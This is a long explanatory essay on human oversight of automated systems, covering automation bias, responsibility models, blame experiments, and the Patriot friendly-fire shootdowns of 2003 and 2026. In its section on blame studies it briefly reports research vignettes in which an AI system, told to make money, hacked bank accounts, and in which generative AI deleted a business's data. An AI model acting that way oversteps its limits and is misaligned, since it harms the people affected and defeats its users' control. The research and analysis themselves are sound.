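Automatic fire can reduce the time for a human check even if the machine is never late. Suppose the system launches as soon as it classifies the track, when the missile is still 22 km away and nothing has looked wrong. The crew can then stop a mistaken shot only during the interceptor's flight, which lasts about 18 seconds at the same average speed as before, and only if they can destroy the interceptor in the air. Firing early is good defence against a real missile, but here it cuts the time for a check by about half.

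### Why a veto is harder than answering an alert

Extra seconds won't help an operator who sees no reason to doubt the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of error. People may fail to act because the automation didn't alert them, or follow it when it is wrong.

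People can fail to question an automated system even when they have far longer than a few seconds. One of Kahn and colleagues' examples is the British Post Office, which relied on a faulty accounting system while 736 people who ran its branches were wrongly prosecuted.

An alert deals with the first stage of a takeover and gives the operator a reason to distrust the automation. If the automation fails without an alert, the operator has neither advantage.

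The driving experiments probably understate this difficulty. Only 34 of the 520 averages that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a takeover request, and the automation that Kuehn and colleagues used never missed a hazard or gave a false alarm. In studies that directly compared conditions with and without a request, the request made drivers only 0.58 seconds faster on average, but a driver who gets no request can still see the hazard through the windscreen.

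Wang and Zhou's recordings come closer to a silent failure. They reviewed 323 cases in which a car was rapidly closing on the vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, the recorded signals missed that vehicle, registered it late or didn't match the video. Wang and Zhou could not tell what caused the mismatch, or whether the car's own system had made the same mistake. The drivers could still see the road for themselves. The recordings include only takeovers, so they would leave out any failure the driver didn't notice.

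Unlike a driver, who can look through the windscreen, an air-defence crew may have no direct view of the aircraft. Bertuccelli describes how a Patriot crew could query an aircraft electronically, look at its flight history or ask other sources, such as a radar plane. These checks take time, and the other sources have to be working.

Siding with the machine isn't always bias, though. Bertuccelli suggested that the stakes might explain why crews kept using automatic mode despite known problems with false targets. Failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the choice were between 1,000 deaths and 10, a crew that only counted lives would fire even if it thought there was just a 1% chance that the missile was real. This optimistically assumes that the interceptor would work, but it means that a crew could shoot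 down a friendly aircraft without having been careless or gullible.

### What helps

Earlier warning helps most, at least in the invented engagement, where detecting the slower missile at 35 km instead of 25 would add 33 seconds. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view about cars, and recommended longer-range sensors over new types of alarm. But a distant radar track may be harder to identify, and Liang and colleagues' review found that drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm.

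Practice has a smaller measured effect. Drivers were about one second faster the second time they took over, but this was in the same experiment, when they had a good idea of what to expect, and real failures are rarer and less familiar. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the system by hand for a short time in every shift, or else training them on simulators, which must be highly realistic if the job needs fast reactions. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to include general strategies as well. According to Bertuccelli, Patriot simulators did not train crews to handle false targets, although these were a known problem.

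Drivers responded about 1.4 seconds faster when the alert used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, although only a handful of studies tested this. The Department for Transport study recommended displays that explain why the car is asking for help. Drivers may still ignore better alerts. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and made their warnings more prominent through a software update, but Kahn and colleagues report that drivers could easily ignore the instructions. The US road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

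For silent failures, the display needs to reveal trouble before the automation disengages. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, want military displays to show operators when this is happening. They also prefer systems that act only with a person's consent over systems that act unless a person vetoes them, except when there is almost no time. Both work for a defence contractor, and they offer no test results.

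Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning needed a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, because training and displays were not enough. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. Air defence has no default as safe as a reactor's automatic shutdown.

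## Do people blame operators beyond their real influence?

Elish's claim concerns how much an operator could affect an outcome and how much other people blame them for it, and researchers can measure both. An operator with eight seconds to judge a radar track, for example, has little influence over the outcome, but people may still blame them. Engineers have mostly studied operators' influence, and psychologists have mostly studied blame.

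### Putting a number on influence

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate a person's share in a decision made jointly with a machine. The measure depends on how well the outcome can be predicted from everything the machine registered, concluded and recommended. If the outcome can always be predicted from that information, the human added nothing and has a share of 0. If the information doesn't help predict the outcome at all, the human's share is 1.

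The model measures unpredictability by entropy, a quantity from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. An event with probability p has an entropy of −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). For a weapon that labels each track and leaves the last word to an operator, the formula is:

human share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the operator's choice of whether to engage, and Y is the machine's label. H(X) is the total uncertainty about the choice, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the label.

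Suppose the machine labels half of all tracks hostile, and the operator follows the labels except for 2% that they reverse at random. Before the observer sees a label, there is a 50% chance of an engagement, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. After the observer sees it, the only uncertainty is whether the operator reversed the label. This remaining uncertainty is 0.02 × 5.64 + 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.14 bits, so the human share is about 14%. The other figures here are calculated the same way.

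| Labels the operator reverses | Human share |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| All | 0% |

The share measures how much the person adds to what the machine already determines, so a high share can come from good judgment or from noise. The last two rows show how easily it can be misread. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets 100%, despite supervising badly. If the operator instead reverses every label, the share is 0%, because anyone who knows the label can predict the choice.

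### Why a good operator may have little influence

Douer and Meyer next calculated the share of a perfect operator. In their imaginary weapon, the machine and the operator each observe a different feature of an object, such as its radar signature and its appearance. Either can mistake something harmless for a target. The operator knows how accurate the machine is and gives its classification of the object the right weight.

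When the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the human share fell below 20%. When it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. These operators had little influence because they sensibly relied on a better instrument, not because they were lazy or gullible. An operator who saw only the machine's own data would have no influence.

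Operators kept more influence if they disagreed with the designers about what mattered. An operator who feared hitting a friendly aircraft far more than the designers did would overrule the machine more often. When the disagreement was large enough, the operator's share of influence rose to 40–50%, even when the machine was three times as good.

Douer and Meyer concluded that a policy of keeping a human in the loop is misleading, because it doesn't guarantee that the human makes any difference. They also found that the operator's share of influence can be the same whether the operator must approve each shot or can only veto it. But that result depends on ignoring time, as they acknowledge. If a Patriot crew runs out of time, the system holds fire when it needs their approval but launches when they can only veto. If operators often run out of time, they will have less real influence than the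 ideal operator in the model.

A bigger difficulty is that the model averages over many decisions, while blame usually concerns one. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events. Under that measure, a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. If an operator could have stopped a mistaken shot with a working veto, nothing else had to change, so N is 0 and the operator's responsibility is 1, the maximum, even though the same operator could have a share near zero in Douer and Meyer's model.

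They reasonably rejected the older measure because designers need to know about future decisions, but it's less obvious which measure suits an inquiry. A board can be right that the operator could have stopped this shot even if an engineer is also right that operators usually contribute almost nothing.

### A spoiled tank of milk

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When one of the factory's 30 milk tanks runs empty, a sensor alerts the control room, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor indicates that a tank is empty when it still contains milk. If the operator acts on the false reading, the detergent ruins the milk.

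Because real alerts are so common, any given alert is right 99.975% of the time. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. So even when an operator thinks there is still milk in the tank, the alert is right about 99.8% of the time. Leaving the control room to check costs the factory about 750 shekels in delay, and flushing a tank that contains milk costs about 5,040. An operator who suspects a false alert would therefore lose an average of 11 shekels by flushing anyway and 748 by checking. The best policy is to always obey the alert, which gives the operator a share of zero.

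Five employees then judged an operator who had done that. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled a tank half an hour earlier and was away on another job when the false alert came. The operator flushed the tank, which cost 10,000 shekels. Of the five employees, the control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, while the shift supervisor thought the operator was fully responsible. The finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave scores similar to the shift supervisor's.

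The operator's calculated influence of zero makes this look like a moral crumple zone, but that figure is open to question because the calculation included only two options, flushing the tank or going to look inside. The supervisor and the managers complained that the operator should have consulted the supervisor, who knew that the tank had just been filled. A full tank lasts about four hours, so that conversation would have shown that the alert was almost certainly false. An operator's measured influence therefore depends on which options the calculation includes. The calculation also used the odds for all alerts, while the managers were judging this one.

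The managers were also more lenient in a second story, where they held the operator only partly responsible. In that story, several hours had passed since the tank was filled, so the operator had better reason to believe the alert. The loss was smaller too, so it isn't clear which difference made the managers more lenient.

In a third story, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was correct. Most of the five respondents thought the operator was right to check, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the cost of the delay. They may only have meant that the operator caused it. Douer and colleagues had one respondent from each job and call the answers anecdotal.

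### When the car and the driver both fail

Psychologists have tested much larger groups, usually with short invented stories called vignettes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had two drivers, one to steer and one to monitor and override, and either could be a human or a machine. In the version most like a supervised weapon, the first driver failed to swerve and the second failed to intervene.

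In the first experiment, 786 American participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, combined the two ratings into these averages.

| Who steers and who monitors | Rating of the one steering | Rating of the one monitoring |
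|---|---|---|
| Machine steers, human monitors | 57 | 73 |
| Human steers, machine monitors | 78 | 53 |
| Human steers, human monitors | 74 | 74 |
| Machine steers, machine monitors | 68 | 69 |

People blamed the human more than the machine in both human-machine pairs. But a human who monitored a machine got about the same blame rating as one who monitored another human (73 and 74). The gap appeared because people blamed the machine less when it had a human partner. In Elish's terms, the human's presence protected the machine, but the human did not absorb the blame the machine avoided.

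These ratings can't be compared directly with a share from Douer and Meyer's model. The ratings for the human and the machine in the first row add up to 130, so participants weren't dividing a fixed amount of blame between them. The vignettes also didn't establish that the human had less control than the machine. Awad and colleagues showed that people can treat the same mistake differently, which is narrower than showing that people assign blame out of proportion to control.

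People also assigned little blame to a human who had done nothing wrong. When a human steered correctly but the machine overrode them and hit the pedestrian, the machine's blame rating was 84 and the human's was 19. If people simply blamed the nearest human, that person's rating would have been much higher.

The effect is smaller than the paper's title suggests. On a 100-point scale, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two experiments. The difference fell to about 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles instead of bare descriptions. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, who also read articles, it was only 2.6 points. A difference that small is weak support for Awad and colleagues' warning that juries would be biased towards clearing carmakers when both drivers had erred.

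The second experiment included a fully automated car whose occupant could do nothing to prevent the crash. The occupant still got a blame rating of 33 when the car failed to swerve. But the car or its maker got 36 when a human drove an ordinary car into a pedestrian, so the occupant's rating may not reflect actual blame. Perhaps people are reluctant to use the bottom of the scale for anybody connected with a death.

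### Drivers who could not take over in time

A better test is to ask the same people how much control the driver had and how much blame the driver deserved. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), with 250 participants, and later excluded 12. In every vignette, a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time met an unfamiliar situation and asked the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to, and the car crashed.

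The driver had been attentive, briefly distracted or distracted for longer. Some distracted drivers had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news, while others' minds had wandered to dinner or holiday plans. Participants rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower than an attentive driver's, and they thought less aware drivers were less able to take control.

Participants who thought the driver was less able did not blame the driver less. They held the driver most responsible, about 56 points more than the manufacturer and 65 more than the car. They held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and whether the distraction was deliberate made no significant difference.

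This experiment comes closest to testing Elish's claim, and it supports her. Still, the participants had a reasonable case for blaming the driver. Many wrote that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and had failed to do it, and being unable to respond because you were reading the news is hardly an excuse. That case is weaker against a driver whose mind wandered, because long periods of monitoring tend to make people's minds wander. It doesn't work at all against the driver who was paying full attention.

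Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants how difficult it is to supervise automation, and people might be more forgiving if they knew. The few participants who mentioned human limits, such as slow reactions, did hold the driver less responsible. Neither this experiment nor those of Awad and colleagues varied the time available to respond, which matters most for a weapons crew. A study could easily describe a driver with two seconds to respond to some participants and a driver with twenty to others, and compare the blame.

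### Taking the blame for an AI colleague

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human partners in an office setting and found a different result. In four experiments with 296 to 602 participants each, people read about a two-member bank team that made a harmful mistake with a loan, such as discriminating against an applicant. The story didn't reveal which member was at fault. Participants held the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, if the other member was an AI than if it was a person.

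Participants who imagined themselves as the human employee also blamed themselves more when they worked with an AI than when they worked with a person. In the first experiment, their ratings were about 48 with an AI and 41 with a person. This is surprising because people usually prefer to blame someone else when the cause of a failure is unclear. The result also fits Elish's worry that operators who believe they were at fault may not defend themselves.

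Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as having little freedom to choose. It follows its instructions, so people assume the human could have questioned or overruled it. The bank employee may have been able to, but in a fast engagement people could make the same assumption about an operator who had no time to do either.

The researchers did not publish their analysis plan in advance, but the effect appeared in all four experiments. Participants blamed the human more when the partner was a machine, which did not happen in the first experiment on cars. The bank vignettes left it unclear who had made the mistake, while the car vignettes said that both drivers had. Uncertainty about the cause may allow people to shift blame towards the human. That would matter for weapons, since investigators can take months to work out what a system displayed and why.

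### When people blame the machine

The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes research led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University on crashes of partly automated cars. People were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the human driver. This contradicts the pattern that Beckers and colleagues found, so the driver is not always the main target of blame, even in cars that require supervision.

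In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI higher than the user on both blame and causation. They also rated the AI as much more able to foresee the outcome, with an average of 68 compared with 38 for the user. A user who gives an innocent instruction is in a different position from a supervisor whose job is to watch for errors.

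In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) used vignettes about military decisions, driving and medicine. Across three experiments with 628 participants, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. The humans and machines in these stories acted independently, so nobody had the job of catching the machine's mistakes. If the results carry over to real weapons, operators may be at greater risk of blame when they supervise a system than when they work beside it.

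Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, for example by deleting a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

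About 36% of the participants had given the AI some of the fault. Three of them first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then added the AI's share to the company's. Another increased the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

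In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of its fault moved to the user or the victim. That figure includes answers from people like the second participant, who only scaled up their earlier answers. Once Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, the figure fell to 27%. The user, whose position is closest to an operator's, gained more than a proportional share in only 16 of 95 answers.

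Even if people blame a machine in an experiment, the operator might still be blamed in court. When these mock jurors could no longer blame the AI, a minority of them singled out the user.

### Ambulance crews judge themselves

The dairy operator defended colleagues in the same profession, but *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) found the opposite in a survey of 34 people at a fire station in Himeji, Japan. The survey asked who would bear the most responsibility if a self-driving ambulance crashed. The crew on board would not have to touch the steering wheel or pedals, and might be treating a patient.

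| Most responsible for a crash | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 (62%) | 19 (56%) |
| Driving system or its maker | 8 (24%) | 9 (26%) |
| Fire department | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) |

Eighteen respondents chose the crew in both situations and gave it, on average, about 85% of the responsibility. They weren't confident that the technology would work. The 34 respondents as a group trusted the ambulance less and felt more anxious about it in emergency driving, but 30 of them named the same responsible party in both situations. One respondent wrote that they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while it was on.

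The survey didn't describe the crash or specify whether the crew could have prevented it. The question also didn't define "operational responsibility," so respondents may have been describing whose job it is to look after the ambulance. Still, the responses suggest that professionals can regard a vehicle as their responsibility even when a machine does all the driving. Soldiers, who learn to answer for their equipment, may well think the same way, but a survey of 34 people at one station isn't enough to establish that.

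### From vignettes to verdicts

People answering a questionnaire know that nobody died and that nobody will lose a job because of their answer. But Awad and colleagues point out that hypothetical judgments differ from real ones mainly when people predict their own behaviour, and less clearly when they judge somebody else's. This gives some reason to trust the experiments as a guide to first reactions, which is when Elish expects most moral crumple zones to form.

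A jury has much more information than study participants do. It hears expert witnesses, receives instructions about the law and discusses the case before deciding. Nguyen and colleagues came somewhat closer to this by training participants in simplified legal tests, such as whether the harm would have happened anyway, and telling them how their percentages would affect how much each side paid. The participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold, so they weren't simply choosing answers to get the result they wanted.

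Some evidence also weighs against the prediction that juries will be lenient with manufacturers. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals. The convictions over Flight 447 suggest that public opinion about an accident can be a poor guide to the verdict.

Accident inquiries have time and technical records that participants in vignette experiments don't get, but both are prone to hindsight bias, which Hawley saw in the Patriot board. Researchers could measure this bias by giving two groups the same console data and telling only one group that the target was friendly. Inquiry findings from real shootdowns are better evidence than any vignette, although there are far fewer cases.

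Commanders' judgments of blame are the hardest to predict. Awad, Beckers, Nguyen and their colleagues all recruited members of the public, who had no stake in the answer. But a commander may have chosen the automatic mode or approved the crew's training, and blaming the operator can draw attention away from those decisions. The participant most like a commander in this research was the shift supervisor at the dairy. The supervisor in the first story had filled the tank and then left the control room, and the real supervisor who read the story held the operator fully responsible.

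## Who was blamed when air defences shot down friendly aircraft?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three men. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted eleven engagements by US Patriot units in that campaign, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against these friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on software and military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents in twelve engagements by including an American F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the plane.

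British and American investigators spent more than a year on the two shootdowns. Enough of their work is public to compare how much control the crews had with how much blame they received.

### Patriot's two modes

Patriot needs a person's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode, where the crew can do little to influence an engagement except halt it. Hawley considers this limited influence the system's main problem.

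He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, the Army could tolerate a high risk of mistakes. Patriot operates in lower and far more crowded airspace, where a computer is much more likely to confuse one object with another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

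That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot. After the war, the Army shortened the crews' training and put less experienced people at the consoles.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2:48 am local time on 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them.

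The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a system known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"). No answer came, so the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The crew had about a minute to decide, which is at the top of the rough range that Bertuccelli gave for identifying a target, but they had little information to go on. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The RAF board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

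The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of what was in the air. Possibly for the same reason, it also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. It could still send queries in the encrypted Mode 4, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault.

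That fault was a silent failure too. The IFF had probably lost power, which the cockpit did not display. The RAF had procedures for flying home without IFF, but the crew could have followed them only if they had known their IFF wasn't working.

The Ministry of Defence doesn't specify which mode the battery was in when it shot down the Tornado, but it describes a crew that decided to engage and launched the missile. If that's right, requiring a person to authorise the shot would not have saved the aircraft, because a person did authorise it. The crew already had control of the decision, so it wasn't handed back to them too late, but the computer had given them a wrong classification.

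Some of the earliest blame fell on the two dead airmen. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a different Patriot unit, recalled in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that the unit first heard that the Tornado's crew were at fault. News accounts later claimed that the crew had failed to turn on their IFF. The RAF board concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, either deliberately or by accident.

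The official findings blamed no individual. On 14 May 2004, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, announced that its investigators had found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Nobody had been charged or disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). CENTCOM attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The same day, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement and the IFF failure.

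### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a further check before it fired again. They had units keep the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launches only if a person authorises it |
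| Automatic | No launch | Launches unless a person stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, an order to bring the launchers to ready only prepares them to fire, but in automatic mode the same order starts an attack if a hostile track is on the screen.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a bombing raid in central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook the plane for a ballistic missile and reported it to a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front detected it too. Riggs reported that this battery's radar showed the supposed missile heading towards the battery.

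In a summary of its investigation released in December 2004, CENTCOM said the matching reports had made operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile" (quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004). But the reports may not have been independent. According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the same interference misled both batteries, so the second report added very little evidence.

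The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered the launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a new type that uses its own seeker to find the target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found White's aircraft.

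According to The Washington Post, CENTCOM instead said in its summary that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs, who relied partly on unnamed sources, supports Hawley's version, in which the order concerned the launchers and the launch followed automatically. The difference affects how much blame the officer could deserve, because in Hawley's version the officer never decided to fire, whereas in CENTCOM's the officer did so on bad evidence.

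A battery about 100 miles further south had almost the same problem that night, when its screens suddenly showed the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a ballistic missile instead of an unknown target. According to Riggs's sources, the officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The battery near the front could have called up similar data to see whether its target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but its missiles launched before anyone checked.

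Two batteries saw similar false missiles on the same night, and the one with more time made the right decision. This is about as close as a real war comes to an experiment on how decision time affects crews, but it is only one comparison, and the crews may have differed in other ways.

### The recommended reprimand

The Army board that recommended a reprimand faulted the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley's objection about hindsight bias is persuasive on that charge. The board's reports are secret, so outsiders can't check what evidence it thought the officer missed. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which made it nearly impossible to reconstruct the events accurately. Without those records, it's hard to see how the board could be confident about what an officer should have noticed in a few seconds.

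His objection is a weaker defence of the order itself. Even without hindsight, the officer in charge of several batteries ought to know whether they will fire on their own. But commanders had created the danger by combining automatic mode with launchers on standby, which meant a routine instruction could trigger a launch. And the board wanted to reprimand the officer for what happened after the launch, when there was least time to act.

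There is some evidence against Hawley's view that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. It is a poor source, though, because it gives no details and is an unofficial, reworded copy of a news story from December 2004.

The reprimand was probably never issued. Hawley mentions only the recommendation. In December 2004 a CENTCOM spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, told The Washington Post that there were no plans to punish anyone and that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Some doubt remains, because a reprimand is an administrative measure and she may not have counted it as disciplinary. She also did not know the outcome of a review of the findings that the head of CENTCOM had requested.

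The tactical director is therefore only a partial example of a moral crumple zone. The officer had limited control, and a board proposed a penalty that seems out of proportion to that control, but CENTCOM apparently did not agree. Neither Hawley nor the newspaper named the officer, so there was also little public blame of a particular person.

White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible or want anyone punished. Months earlier, he had told Riggs he was worried that low-ranking soldiers might become scapegoats for technical problems. Many participants in the blame experiments were harsher than he was, though they had far less reason to be angry.

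### What investigators found beyond the crews

The Army first asked about the operators. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who was in charge of air defence at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep people vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about the operators' trust in the automation.

Hawley's team agreed that the crews had trusted the system too much, but traced this to decisions that software engineers, trainers, commanders and others had made years earlier. They called the underlying problem "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated functions without working out what would be left for the operators or whether people could do it. Bainbridge had given a similar warning twenty years before.

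Hawley had a stake in this conclusion because he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and the shootdowns proved him right. But other investigators reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and only nine enemy missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending.

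With so many friendly aircraft, even a very rare error is likely to happen eventually. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But there were so few real missiles that those two mistakes made up 18% of the American engagements.

The proportion of false missiles on the screens was much higher. Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks. If there were 200 of them and nine real missiles, about 96% of the missile symbols would have been false. But Riggs's sources said the track the crew near Karbala saw looked highly credible and unlike any earlier false track, so the high proportion doesn't mean the crew should have assumed it was false.

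Some people had long known about these problems. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but crews' training did not include this information. The false tracks had also appeared in Jordan before the invasion. Riggs quoted a complaint from an internal Army document that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. While Riggs was in Kuwait, an employee of Raytheon, the company that makes Patriot, burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

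The Defense Science Board found similar neglect of IFF. It said that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. The board also found that air defence systems could not reliably share what they detected, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The operators could not fix either problem.

The Army's inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. If this was the same board that recommended the reprimand, it proposed to penalise one officer while finding that the Army had not prepared its crews for the job.

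Better training might not have been enough. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators would probably not have reduced the risk much, since they would still have had little time or information to overrule the system. The article blames the way the Army and Raytheon developed Patriot, which put off most testing with users until it was too late to change the basic design. This explanation fits the crew that fired on White better than the crew further south, who had enough time and information to question what the screen showed.

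These findings largely cleared the operators, but the public accounts record no resulting consequences for anyone else. The reprimand is the only individual penalty Hawley mentions. When investigators trace the causes to twenty-five years of design, testing and training, hardly anyone's share of the responsibility is large enough to punish.

Patriot's reputation survived as well. The Defense Science Board called its missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success", because no enemy missile it engaged had caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. A Raytheon spokesman told SpaceNews that the report had validated that the system performed as designed. That may well be true, but it's a weak defence when the design was the problem. The computer correctly applied its programmers' criteria when it classified the Tornado as a missile.

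### Putting a person back in charge

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support them. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, thought operators could have more control without slowing the system down too much. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told SpaceNews he hoped the accidents would not lead to changes that slowed future operations.

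After White's death, the Air Force had already tried a stricter remedy, requiring Patriot units to get its permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical. The rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky that the Iraqis fired no more ballistic missiles. The restrictions were still broadly in place when he wrote in 2017.

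Engineers later replaced the standby arrangement with a feature called Weapon Safe. Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that when it is on, the operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. This gives commanders the second look they had wanted in 2003, without the system firing as soon as it is made ready. But if the crew runs out of time to consent, the system won't fire at a real missile either.

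Requiring an operator's consent helps only to the extent that the operator can judge the target. The Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen their training much. A later test of Patriot found that operating the system still required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Similar mistakes continued in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

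According to Riggs, the day after White's death the battery near the front had fifteen ballistic missiles on its screens at once and had lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. If one had been a real missile, the crew could have been killed because the officers held fire.

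### The losses of 2026

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait late on 1 March 2026, Washington time, early in the US war with Iran. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

Many people first guessed that the Patriot system, which Kuwait also operates, was responsible. Four days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a Kuwaiti Patriot missile as the generally accepted cause and treated the incident as a warning about AI. The commentary acknowledged that the cause might never be known and mentioned a competing report that a fighter aircraft was responsible.

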